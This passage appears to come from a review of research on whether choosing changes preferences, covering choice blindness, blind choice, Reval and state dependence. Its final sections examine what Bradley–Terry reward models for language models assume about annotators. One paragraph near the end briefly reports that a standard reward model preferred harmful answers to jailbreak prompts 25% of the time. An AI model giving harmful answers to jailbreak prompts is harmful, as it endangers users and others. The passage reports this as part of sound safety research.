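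In a second experiment, Voigt and colleagues had one group of 33 people bid on snacks that were available to buy and another group of 33 bid on snacks that were not. For available snacks, choosing raised bids for chosen items and lowered bids for rejected ones, each by a little under half a standard deviation. For unavailable snacks, the overall test was barely significant and the follow-up tests were not significant. Voigt and colleagues conclude that preferences change only when choices matter. But a clear result in one group and a borderline result in the other don't establish that the groups differ, and availability made no difference in the first experiment.

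A brain-imaging experiment by Izuma and colleagues, *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010), also compared choices made before and after the second rating. Choosing changed people's ratings as well as activity in the striatum, a brain area involved in reward. This makes it less likely that people only adjusted what they told the experimenter. However, the effect on ratings was significant only by a one-tailed test, which is less strict because it looks for an effect in one direction.

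### Choosing without seeing the options

Blind choice prevents the selection artifact because existing preferences can't guide the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations, then told them that the names of two destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to read. People had to pick the left or the right one, but only meaningless symbols appeared. After each choice, the screen showed two destinations, with a star above the one the person had supposedly picked. People later rated the starred destinations higher than before, while their ratings of the others didn't change. When a computer openly made the choice for two further groups, neither set of ratings changed.

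The evidence is modest. The rise for chosen destinations was significant, but the difference between chosen and rejected ones fell just short of significance, and all the trips were imaginary. The economist Steinar Holden objects that picking between two things you can't see, when you hardly prefer one to the other, is too unlike an ordinary decision to count as a choice. His objection matters more for what happens when Ruth weighs crisps against chocolate than for whether people's beliefs about their own choices can affect their preferences.

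In a design called implicit choice, people weigh real options, but they never choose between the two items that the experimenter wants to compare. Suppose Ruth gives crisps and chocolate the same rating. The experimenter pairs the crisps with something she rated lower, such as rice cakes, and the chocolate with something she rated higher, such as cashews. She will probably choose the crisps and reject the chocolate, and the experimenter can then see whether her ratings of the two move apart.

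Alós-Ferrer and three colleagues introduced this method in 2012 and found that preferences did shift after a choice. But they initially left out cases in which people chose unexpectedly, and as Izuma and Murayama point out, this brings some of the artifact back. If Ruth takes the rice cakes, she may have rated the crisps too high, and excluding her leaves only people who like crisps at least as much as they said. The researchers also ran an analysis that kept every case and classified the items by the choices they expected people to make. This avoids the artifact, and spreading was still significant. The analysis probably understates the effect, since it counts some rejected items as chosen.

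### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues varied what people thought they had chosen. An experimenter showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most of the time people didn't notice, and they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness, and they later found it with jam and tea in a supermarket and with opinions on moral questions.

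Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether swapping photographs affected later preferences. Forty people each chose from 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the photographs in three pairs. The participants rated the two faces straight away, chose from all the pairs again, and then rated every face on its own.

| | Pairs without a swap | Pairs with a swap |
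|---|---|---|
| Lead of the originally chosen face in the first ratings | 1.49 points | −0.35 points |
| People chose the same face again | 93% | 57% |
| Lead of the originally chosen face in the final ratings | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

The swaps were random, so the faces people originally preferred can't explain the difference between the columns. People noticed about a third of the swaps, some of them only when the experimenter asked at the end. The table rightly includes the noticed swaps. People chose the same face again 44% of the time when they didn't notice the swap and 83% of the time when they did. Part of that difference may come from selection, since people with a strong preference may be more likely to notice a swap.

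A person who receives the wrong photograph also spends longer looking at it, and people often come to like things they have seen more of. To test whether this explains the shift, Johansson and colleagues openly gave another 20 people the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds. These people chose the same face again 78% of the time, compared with 88% when they had looked at the chosen photograph, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In a matching group with secret swaps, the rate fell from 83% to 62%. Extra viewing time therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could explain some of it.

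The statistical tests also treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The fall from 93% to 57% is still large. People both believed they had chosen the face and gave reasons for liking it, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the fall.

These experiments, together with blind choice, are the best evidence that the effect is causal, because chance decided which option people thought they had chosen. The cause they identify is a belief about a choice, even a false one. In the notation used earlier, h is the effect of Ruth's past choices, but in the experiment with faces, people's later preferences changed even though their actual choices stayed the same. An ordinary choice may therefore affect preferences largely because people remember it, or think they do.

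### How large the effect is

In 2013, Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that accounted for the selection artifact and found a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies had found 0.61. If results follow a normal curve, a d of 0.61 means that a randomly picked person who has made a choice will show more spreading than one who hasn't about 67% of the time. With a d of 0.26, this falls to 57%.

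Four studies are few, and individual results vary. In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, Holden (2009) asked people to compare the items explicitly and found no change after choices between items they liked unequally, and at most weak evidence of change after choices between items they liked equally. According to Voigt and colleagues, *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) reports one experiment with no effect and another in which only preferences for the rejected items changed.

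In a later and much larger meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs meant to remove the artifact. They found a d of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and several methods of analysis supported a real effect. They found no evidence that the result arose because journals prefer positive results.

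This makes it hard to argue that choosing has no effect on how people rate things. The size of the effect is less certain. The studies averaged about 51 participants, and checks for publication bias can miss it, especially when most studies are small. The average effect also reflects any flaws in the studies' designs, such as control choices that are noisier than the choices they stand in for.

The corrected experiments also differ in which item's value changed. In the blind-choice experiment, only the chosen destinations gained value. In Izuma's brain-imaging experiment, only the rejected items lost value, and in Voigt's experiments with bids, both changed. So it is too early to say that choosing mainly makes people like the chosen item more, or that it mainly makes them like the rejected item less.

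### How long it lasts

Nearly all of these experiments measured preferences within a single session. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, tested whether the change lasts for years. Thirty-nine students rated holiday destinations. Nineteen then chose between pairs of destinations, while a computer chose for the other 20. All of them rated the destinations again a few minutes later, and 18 rated them once more after two and a half to three years. Those who had made their own choices still rated the destinations they had picked in hard choices higher than they had at first.

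This result is much weaker than it sounds, because only nine people from each group returned and the selection artifact can last for years. If Ruth has always liked Greece slightly more than Thailand but once gave them the same rating, she will tend to choose Greece now and rate it higher in three years. Johansson and colleagues describe the experiment as a follow-up to blind choices. Blind choices would have ruled out this artifact, but these students could see the destinations they were choosing between, so the result depends on the control group.

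The students in the control group made their own choices only at the end, about six months after their final ratings. Izuma and Murayama object that choices made so much later may contain a different amount of noise. In the example with crisps and chocolate, suppose Ruth takes the crisps 80% of the time now, but would take them only 60% of the time in three years because her tastes drift. Her choices now would produce an artifact of 0.6 in ratings given a few minutes later, while her choices in three years would produce an artifact of 0.2 in the same ratings. Subtracting one from the other would give a false effect of 0.4. For the final ratings, the bias could go the other way, because the control group chose much closer in time to those ratings than the other group did. Sharot and colleagues report that the group who chose for themselves changed more than the control group in the first session,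 but they don't report a significant difference between the groups after three years.

*When Flexibility Is Stable* reports a better-controlled result that lasted a week. People decided whether to pay for each smell before they knew what it would be, so existing preferences couldn't have guided their decisions. They later rated the smells they had paid for as more pleasant and the free ones as less pleasant, both straight away and a week later. But as Johansson and colleagues point out, nobody was choosing between two smells, and people may value things more when they have paid for them. The experiment shows that a decision can affect liking for a week, but not that an ordinary choice between two snacks does.

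What happens after the choice may also matter. In 1971, Victor Vroom and Edward Deci found that people's inflated opinion of an option they had chosen faded once they experienced it, while their lower opinion of the rejected option persisted. Someone who takes the crisps soon finds out what they are like, but learns nothing new about the chocolate. However, the study long predates the corrected designs, and we would also expect the lower opinion to persist if people had liked the rejected option less from the start.

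## Whether the change comes from choosing or from deliberating

When Ruth rates crisps higher after choosing them, the increase could come from the choice or from what she thought about while making it. Free-choice experiments rarely separate the two, because everyone who chooses also deliberates. Zylberberg and colleagues looked for changes in value in a long series of ordinary choices, without asking for a second rating.

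They reanalysed data that Bakkour's group had collected from 30 people. Each person first stated how much they would pay, from $0 to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then made 210 choices between pairs of these snacks in a brain scanner, with up to three seconds for each choice. Every snack appeared seven times, and 60 of the pairs appeared twice. At the end, each person received the snack they had chosen on one randomly drawn trial.

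People picked the snack with the higher stated value only 64% of the time. To find out whether the stated values were wrong, Zylberberg and colleagues also predicted each choice from the same person's choices on other trials. These predictions were more accurate than those from stated values for 26 of the 30 people. In simulations where the stated values were correct and only the choices were noisy, the stated values predicted choices better. The values behind the real choices must therefore have differed from the stated ones, but they could still have been constant. For example, Ruth may have said $1 for crisps that were always worth $2 to her.

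The results for repeated pairs are harder to reconcile with fixed values. People were more likely to give the same answer twice when fewer trials separated the two presentations of a pair, as Birnbaum had found with gambles. Memory for recent answers could again explain some of this effect.

### The Reval algorithm

Zylberberg and colleagues used an algorithm called Reval to measure how far the values moved. It starts each snack at its stated value. After every choice, it adds a fixed amount δ to the value of the chosen snack and subtracts δ from the value of the rejected one, and the new values apply the next time either snack appears. For each person, they searched for the δ that best predicted that person's choices. It averaged $0.18 and was above zero for everyone.

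Suppose Ruth said she would pay $1.50 for crisps and $1.40 for chocolate, and she then chooses the crisps. With δ at $0.18, the value of the crisps rises to $1.68 and that of the chocolate falls to $1.22, so the gap grows from 10 cents to 46. A snack she chose every time would gain $1.08 between its first appearance and its seventh, which is more than a third of the scale.

Some of that gain may not reflect a change in what she likes. If crisps were worth $2 to Ruth from the start and she said $1, she will keep taking them and Reval will keep raising its estimate of their value towards $2. This is another form of the selection artifact. To test for it, Zylberberg and colleagues also ran Reval backwards, from the last trial to the first. If values are fixed, the order of the trials carries no information, and Reval should predict choices equally well in both directions. It predicted them better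 in the true order (p < 0.0001), which is good evidence against fixed values, provided that people's error rates didn't change during the session.

If Reval predicts choices better when run forwards than backwards, that isn't evidence that choosing changed the values. People stated their values before the first trial, so if Ruth's tastes drift for reasons unrelated to her choices, her stated values will be most accurate at the start of the session and least accurate at the end. Running Reval backwards applies those values first to the last trials, where they fit worst. Even so, Reval run backwards predicted choices better than the stated values did. Ruth's later choices can't have affected her earlier ones, but they can help predict them if the same taste produced both, or if the earlier choices influenced the later ones.

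The revised values also did better on data that Reval hadn't used. Some pairs with close stated values had very different revised values, and people had chosen quickly between them. In the brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that tracks the value of options, followed the revised value of the chosen snack even after allowing for its stated value. The difference between the revised and stated values didn't predict this activity by itself. That difference is δ times a tally of how often the person had taken the snack rather than left it, so there is no sign that the activity reflected only the tally. These results suggest that the revised values are closer to what people wanted at each moment, but they don't show why the values changed.

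Zylberberg and colleagues then applied Reval to two other snack experiments. In one, by Folke and colleagues, people chose from every pair of 16 snacks twice, and the true order again did better than the reverse. In the other, by Sepulveda and colleagues, Reval improved the predictions but the order made no significant difference. The 31 people in that experiment switched every 40 trials between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues suspect that the switching affected values in a way Reval doesn't capture. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so for now the order test has succeeded in two experiments out of three.

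The journal eLife published its reviewers' comments on an early version of the study by Zylberberg and colleagues. One reviewer pointed out that any measure of value goes out of date if values keep changing, so the poor predictions weren't specific to stated prices. The reviewer also noted that all the data came from food, which people may value differently from minute to minute as their bodies' needs change. Nobody in the study ate between choices, whereas outside the laboratory Ruth would eat the crisps she picked and might then want crisps less, which would make δ negative.

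### A model in which choosing has no effect

Zylberberg and colleagues think values change while people deliberate, and they built a version of the drift-diffusion model to show that this could produce their results. Every 40 milliseconds, Ruth draws one sample of how good the crisps seem and one of how good the chocolate seems, and she adds up the differences until the total reaches a bound. The noise in each sample is independent in the standard model, but in their correlated-evidence model each sample of a snack resembles the one before it. When crisps next appear, the sampling resumes from roughly where it stopped, whichever snack Ruth chose and even if she has seen twenty other pairs in between.

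They fitted this model to the real choices and response times, used it to simulate new choices, and ran Reval on those. The best δ was above zero for every simulated person, and the values were similar in size to those from the real data. Reval also performed better with the true order than with the reversed order.

A simpler example shows why this happens. Suppose Ruth is in a salty mood half the time and a sweet mood the other half, and always takes the snack that suits her mood. Each time the pair reappears, her mood has a 60% chance of having carried over and a 40% chance of having been drawn afresh, in which case it matches the old one half the time. So she repeats her earlier answer 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. Reval would raise the value of crisps whenever she took them, although her next mood doesn't depend on what she took.

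The simulations show that correlated evidence is enough to produce the pattern, but other processes might too. Zylberberg and colleagues call their model a proof of principle, and they didn't compare it with one in which choices change values. The reviewer suggested another alternative, in which past choices give a snack a head start. If the two snacks are equally good and the bound is 1, starting the evidence at 0.2 instead of 0 raises the probability of choosing crisps from 50% to 60%. Ruth would then favour crisps out of habit without valuing them more. Response times could help tell a head start from a higher value, because with fixed bounds a head start mainly affects quick choices, while a higher value affects quick and slow choices equally.

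The model also represents cravings crudely. In the fitted versions, samples of a snack's value one second apart had an average correlation of only about 0.11, and the value changed only while the person was considering that snack. A real craving for salt would fade with time and raise the value of crisps, pretzels and salted nuts together. Researchers could test for this without a new experiment by checking whether taking crisps predicts taking other salty snacks soon afterwards.

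Zylberberg and colleagues also tried a version of Reval that let the two snacks' values change by different amounts, and found that the chosen snack gained more value than the rejected one lost. They attribute this to people looking longer at the snack they end up choosing, which gives its value more time to change.

### Thinking harder about close options

Douglas Lee and several collaborators propose that deliberation improves people's estimates of value. On this view, Ruth's first rating is a quick guess. If she rates two snacks about the same, she thinks harder, notices things she had overlooked, and revises her estimates until she is confident enough to choose. Her next rating keeps some of these revisions. Lee and Pezzulo's *Choice-Induced Preference Change under a Sequential Sampling Model Framework* (2022) builds this idea into a model of accumulating evidence, in which people first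 rate a snack on only its most prominent attributes and consider others when a choice is hard.

Ruth might rate crisps and chocolate at 7 each on taste alone, then remember that lunch is hours away. If she raises chocolate to 8 because it is more filling and lowers crisps to 6 because they are less so, she takes the chocolate. Her values would have moved apart even if someone had interrupted her before she chose, so this change isn't part of h, the effect of past choices.

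Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, tested value refinement against dissonance theory with 123 people. Participants rated 108 sweet snacks and reported how sure they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice. If refinement is right, ratings should spread more when people were unsure about the snacks, because there is more left to work out, and when they ended up confident in their choice. Lee and Daunizeau argue that dissonance theory predicts the opposite in both cases, since people have more to explain away when they reject something they were sure they liked or feel uneasy about a choice.

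Both relationships were in the direction refinement predicts. Ratings spread by an average of 5.0 points among people who chose between the first and second ratings, and 2.6 among people who chose after both. However, the selection artifact can also link spreading to confidence, because a confident choice suggests that Ruth liked one snack more than her first rating showed. The link was stronger among people who chose between the ratings, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). For certainty about the ratings, the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.096).

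Lee and Daunizeau also cite the blind-choice experiment by Sharot and colleagues, in which people had nothing to deliberate about. The spread was only 0.07. In other experiments by the same researchers, it was 0.38 after ordinary choices and 0.11 when people chose last. If the difference of 0.27 is the whole effect of making a decision, believing that one has chosen accounts for about a quarter of it. But this estimate comes from comparing separate experiments, and Holden's objection that a blind pick is hardly a choice applies too.

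Some evidence suggests that the change happens after the choice. In experiments that Lee and Daunizeau review, researchers disturbed activity in the frontal cortex after people had chosen, and this reduced the spreading. Lee and Daunizeau reply that the disturbance may have damaged revisions people had already made while deciding. They accept that deliberating and choosing may both contribute.

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tried to measure the change before people reported a choice. They had 178 people rate 100 snacks online on a 100-point scale, choose from 50 pairs, and rate the snacks again. One group clicked on the snack they preferred. Another group rated both snacks on sliders before clicking. A third group only set the sliders, and the snack with the higher rating counted as their choice.

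| Group | Spread by the time of the choice | Spread by the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Click only | Not measured | 2.1 points |
| Sliders, then click | 4.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Sliders only | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |

The ratings had already spread before anyone reported a choice, and then about half to two-thirds of the spread disappeared. Noise could produce much of this pattern. In the sliders-only group, the chosen snack is defined as the one with the higher slider. Suppose Ruth likes two snacks equally, and each of her ratings has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 points. On average, the higher slider will lead by 6.8 points, and this lead will vanish at the next rating. Lee and Holyoak had no group that made its choices last. They used Lee and Pezzulo's simulation method to argue that noise couldn't explain everything, but that method had not clearly separated refinement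 from dissonance in earlier data.

A better check is to count how often each measure disagreed with the other two. In the click-only group, the first rating disagreed with both the choice and the final rating in 9% of cases, while the final rating disagreed with both the choice and the first rating in 6%. If values are fixed and both ratings are equally noisy, these figures should be the same. The difference suggests that people learned something about the snacks in between, although practice with the scale could also have made their final ratings more accurate.

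### State dependence and persistent taste

Economists face the same problem with people's work histories. Someone who was unemployed last year is more likely to be unemployed this year. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. Unemployment may itself harm a person's later prospects, which he calls true state dependence. Or some people may have been more prone to unemployment all along, so that past unemployment only appears to matter. He calls this spurious state dependence.

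Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If drawing red stands for taking crisps, the urns represent different accounts of choice.

| What happens to the urns | Do past draws predict later ones? | Counterpart in choice |
|---|---|---|
| All urns are the same and never change | No | One stable taste, with noise |
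| Urns differ between people but never change | Yes | Stable tastes that differ between people |
| Drawing red adds more red balls | Yes | Choosing changes the taste |
| After each draw, random balls replace some of the old ones, whatever the colour drawn | Yes, but old draws count for less | Tastes drift by themselves |

An analyst who ignores differences between people will exaggerate the effect of past choices. Suppose half of all people take crisps 80% of the time, the other half take them 20% of the time, and past choices have no effect on anyone. Four out of five people who took crisps last time belong to the group that likes them, so 68% of those who took crisps will take them again, compared with 32% of those who didn't. In the pooled data, having taken crisps last time seems to raise the chance of taking them now by 36 percentage points.

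Heckman's simplest remedy is to give each person an intercept of their own:

present choice = φ + δ × (number of past choices of the same kind) + random error,

where φ is the person's lasting tendency and δ is the effect of each past choice. This deals with tastes that differ but stay fixed. It doesn't deal with drift. When Heckman studied the employment of married women, the unobserved influences on their decisions faded over time, much like preferences in the Markov true-and-error model, so a fixed intercept wasn't enough. Past work still made later work more likely for women past their childbearing years, but methods that handled the unobserved influences badly greatly overstated the effect. Reval has a similar weakness. The stated values take the place of the intercepts, and δ absorbs any drift away from them.

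Sometimes no analysis of the choices can separate the explanations. Suppose each person draws from an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball, and after every draw puts the ball back along with another of the same colour. The second draw has a two-thirds chance of matching the first. Now suppose the urns never change, but the share of red balls, p, differs between people and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The second draw matches the first with probability p² + (1 − p)², which also averages two-thirds across people. Any longer sequence of colours also has the same probability in both cases. The draws change the urns in the first case and only reveal what was in them in the second, but we can't tell which is happening from the colours alone.

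### When history is only information

*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) works out what choices look like if past choices predict later ones only by revealing tastes. In its main model, a person's utility follows a random process that their choices don't affect. The person knows their utility at each moment, but the analyst doesn't. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to do so in 2020 because the earlier vote reveals political preferences that tend to last.

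In one special case, tastes carry over from one occasion to the next with a fixed probability and are otherwise redrawn, like Ruth's salty and sweet moods. Frick and colleagues show that this produces a pattern marketing researchers have called brand loyalty. Customers can therefore look loyal to a brand even if buying it doesn't make them like it more.

The theory rules out some behaviour. Suppose 60% of people choose crisps over chocolate, and 60% still choose crisps when raisins are also on offer. Anyone who would choose crisps from all three would also choose them over chocolate alone, so the equal shares mean the same people choose crisps from both menus. Their later choices must then have the same frequencies whichever menu they saw first. If rejecting raisins made people less likely to choose raisins later, the theory would fail this test. But the test would miss a change that affected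 only the chosen snack, because that change would be the same with either menu.

As with Birnbaum's model, one person's choices can't test the theory if preferences may change at any time. Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, therefore derive tests for data on many people who face different sequences of menus. They assume that the menus don't influence how tastes evolve. They applied their test to 2,135 people who chose between lotteries online. About 8% made choices that no fixed utility could explain, but the group's choices as a whole were consistent with utilities that change by themselves.

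Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, studies the opposite case, in which observed behaviour feeds back into preferences. Pramanik proves that if this feedback shows up in choice frequencies in a certain way, no dynamic random utility model can reproduce those frequencies. The feedback works through what observers infer from behaviour, as when investors react to the mood of a market, so the theory doesn't directly cover Ruth liking crisps more because she took them.

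### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Chance has to decide something that people normally decide for themselves. Depending on what that is, the explanations make different predictions.

| Experiment | If tastes only drift | If deliberating changes values | If choosing changes values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance decides which pair people see first, and everyone then chooses between crisps and chocolate | No difference | Possible difference | Difference |
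| Chance decides which snack people believe they chose | No difference | No difference | Values follow the supposed choice |
| People weigh up two snacks, and chance decides whether they then have to choose | No difference | No difference | Values further apart after a choice |
| Chance decides whether people weigh up two snacks at all, and nobody chooses | No difference | Values further apart after weighing | No difference |

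An experimenter could randomise menus by first offering half the participants crisps or rice cakes and the other half crisps or cashews. Alós-Ferrer and Granic did much the same with lotteries and found almost no effect on later choices. A larger effect could still have come from deliberation, because comparing crisps with rice cakes may bring health to mind, while comparing them with cashews may not.

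Assigned choices avoid that problem. In the example with moods, Ruth repeats her own choices 80% of the time, but if chance assigned her first snack, she would later choose it only 50% of the time. The experiments with swapped photographs come closest to assigning choices, but participants also gave reasons for their supposed choice. Swapping the photographs without asking for reasons would show how much of the shift depends on giving reasons.

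A lottery can also separate the effect of choosing a snack from the effect of eating it. Frick and colleagues discuss schools that allocate places by lottery, where the applicants who lose the draw wanted the same school as those who win. If Ruth and others pick crisps and a coin decides who eats them, any later difference between winners and losers comes from the eating. This would address the reviewer's concern that nobody in the snack experiments ate between choices.

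Deliberation without choice is the hardest to arrange. If nobody chooses, there is no chosen snack whose rating could rise, so the experimenter has to measure the gap between the two ratings, whichever snack is ahead. Ruth may also silently decide on the crisps before she learns that she doesn't have to answer. Asking her to describe what each snack would be like to eat, without mentioning a choice, would make a silent decision less likely, but she might then think about the snacks differently than she would when choosing.

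## What Bradley–Terry reward models assume about the people who judge

Developers of language models rely on choices much like Ruth's. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developers train a reward model on many such picks, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual method of training the reward model treats annotators the way the noise account treats Ruth.

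### Fitting a reward to comparisons

To build a reward model, Lambert explains, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Call this number r(x, y), the reward for answer y to prompt x. If an annotator chose answer c and rejected answer d, the loss for that comparison is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. This is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. If 73% of annotators pick the same answer from a pair, the average loss on that pair is lowest when their answer leads by 1, since σ(1) = 0.73.

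The loss depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example in which adding a different constant to the rewards in each situation leaves every predicted choice unchanged. So if a poem scores 3 and a recipe for another prompt scores 2, we can't conclude that people like the poem more.

Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards without drifting far from its starting point. In the ideal case, it ends up giving answer y with a probability proportional to

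π₀(y) × e^(r(x, y)/λ),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving that answer and λ sets the penalty for drifting. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and one scores 1 point higher. The trained model will give the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if λ is 1, and over 99% of the time if λ is 0.2. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same relationship to train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It makes the same assumptions about annotators.

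### Five assumptions

A developer has to make five assumptions to treat r as a measure of what people want, but can sometimes do without four of them if the goal is only to rank answers.

| Assumption | Does a correct ranking require it? | Do correct differences require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer has one scalar reward | Yes | Yes |
| The noise is logistic | No, if it is symmetric, the same for all pairs, and the comparisons are balanced | Yes |
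| Judgments are independent | No, if their frequencies still settle at the right values | No, on the same condition |
| Annotators are interchangeable | Not if they differ only in how noisy they are | Yes |
| The reward doesn't depend on how or when someone asks | Not if the effects cancel out between the two answers | Yes, unless they cancel exactly in each comparison |

A scalar reward rules out circular preferences, and the function that computes it must also be flexible enough to fit the annotators' comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a proof that a reward model using a weighted sum of an answer's features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This happens because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

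The choice of a logistic curve matters less for ranking if all the answers face similar opponents, but it can change the ranking if they don't. Suppose annotators choose A over B 75% of the time, B over D 75% of the time, and C over D 86% of the time. With logistic noise, A is 2.2 above D and C is 1.8 above it. With noise that produces more extreme errors (a Cauchy distribution), A is 2.0 above D and C is 2.1 above it, so C now ranks above A. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) learns the curve from the data instead of assuming it is logistic, and requires only that it never falls. The learned curve can be flat in the middle, in which case the model treats answers as tied when it has too little data to rank them. But the model still uses one curve for all pairs, so it can't represent the choice between Paris, Rome and Paris plus a dollar.

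If judgments aren't independent, the main problem is false confidence. Suppose annotators label similar pairs in sittings of ten, and labels from the same sitting have a correlation of 0.5. A thousand labels then contain about as much information as 180 independent ones.

Annotators may not be judging the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently, so repeating a question wouldn't reveal the difference.

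The way an experimenter presents a comparison can change the fitted difference between two answers without changing their ranking. Suppose A's utility is 1 higher than B's, but annotators add 2 to whichever answer is on the left. They choose A 95% of the time when it is on the left and 27% of the time when it is on the right. If A is on each side half the time, they choose it in 61% of comparisons, and the fitted difference is 0.45 instead of 1. Randomising the sides preserves the ranking here, but it wouldn't help if annotators favoured longer answers, since an answer's length is the same on either side.

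### When the inconsistency is only noise

If all five assumptions hold, enough labels will recover the reward, apart from an arbitrary constant for each prompt. For two responses whose true rewards differ by 1, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.23 with 100 labels and 0.02 with 10,000.

Disagreement is useful in this case, because the size of the minority shows how large the difference in utility is. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent developers nonetheless reduce the labels to a majority vote before training. This preserves the ranking of the answers but exaggerates the differences between them. With a true difference of 1, the majority of three annotators favours the better answer 82% of the time, so the fitted difference is 1.5. As the number of annotators grows, the majority is almost always right and the fitted difference grows without limit.

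Some annotators are noisier than others, and a standard repair gives each of them a reliability γ. In the version that *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses for comparison with its own method, the probability that annotator k chooses answer i over answer j is

σ(γₖ(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

Suppose two answers are 2 points apart, half the annotators have a reliability γ of 2, and the rest have a γ of 0.25. The first group chooses the better answer 98% of the time and the second group 62% of the time. A model that treats all annotators as equally reliable estimates a difference of 1.4 from the pooled rate of 80%. A model with separate reliabilities gives more weight to the consistent group and can recover the true difference of 2, once the analyst has fixed the scale of γ.

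This repair requires several labels from each annotator and a record of who gave them. It also treats unusual tastes as carelessness. If someone reliably prefers the answers that most people reject, the best-fitting γ for that person is negative, so each of their labels counts in favor of the answer they rejected. If γ isn't allowed to be negative, it falls to zero and their labels have no effect.

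### When annotators construct their values

On the construction account, an annotator's values may depend on the previous prompt, the wording of the instructions or the time of day. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. The reward model has to average over these contexts, and it averages the choices annotators make in them rather than the utilities behind those choices.

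Suppose answer A, like the crisps in an earlier example, is worth 1 more than answer B on 60% of occasions and 3 less on the other 40%. Annotators choose A 60% of the time, so the fitted difference is

ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41,

although the mean difference in utility is −0.6. More labels only make the +0.41 more precise. Training the language model then magnifies the mistake. If it originally gave the two answers equally often and λ is 0.1, it will give A 98% of the time.

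The reward model would do better if the annotators were noisier. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry formula within each context instead of always picking the answer they prefer at that moment. They then choose A 73% of the time when it is 1 better and 5% of the time when it is 3 worse, or 46% overall. The fitted difference is −0.17, which at least has the right sign. With this kind of noise, people choose more consistently when their preference is strong, so the choice frequencies contain some information about strength.

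The result also depends on which contexts the annotators were in. If A is better in only 45% of the contexts where people use the finished product, a reward model trained on users' choices would score B 0.20 higher than A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the problem in a simulation in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their own number. Options of 0.8 or more were worth twice their number half the time and nothing the other half, so their average worth was also their own number. A standard reward model badly underrated these uncertain options. An option worth 0.9 on average wins only half of its comparisons, the same as an option that is always worth 0.4, so with enough data the model scores them equally.

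One solution would be to ask for ratings instead of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary regression on people's utilities recovers the mean, which would be −0.6 for A and B. But different people may use a rating scale differently, and preference reversals show that stated values can be biased in ways that choices aren't.

Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version, the rewards for an answer follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

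P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ).

This is Thurstone's law with unequal dispersions and no correlation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is also a special case of a model that gives each answer a distribution of scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion applied to each pair. In the normal-curve version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in reward when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness data alone, and only 53% when it was trained on both. The drop correctly indicated that the input lacked information relevant to the judgements.

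The method also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the distributional method, which doesn't assume a normal curve, reduced this to 13% when it scored each answer by a very pessimistic estimate of its reward. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

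However, a wide distribution doesn't show whether annotators disagreed, changed their minds or made mistakes, and a pessimistic score penalises a contested answer whatever the reason. The normal-curve version also gets the example with A and B wrong. Because a normal curve is symmetric, the model can predict 60% for A only by giving A the higher mean.

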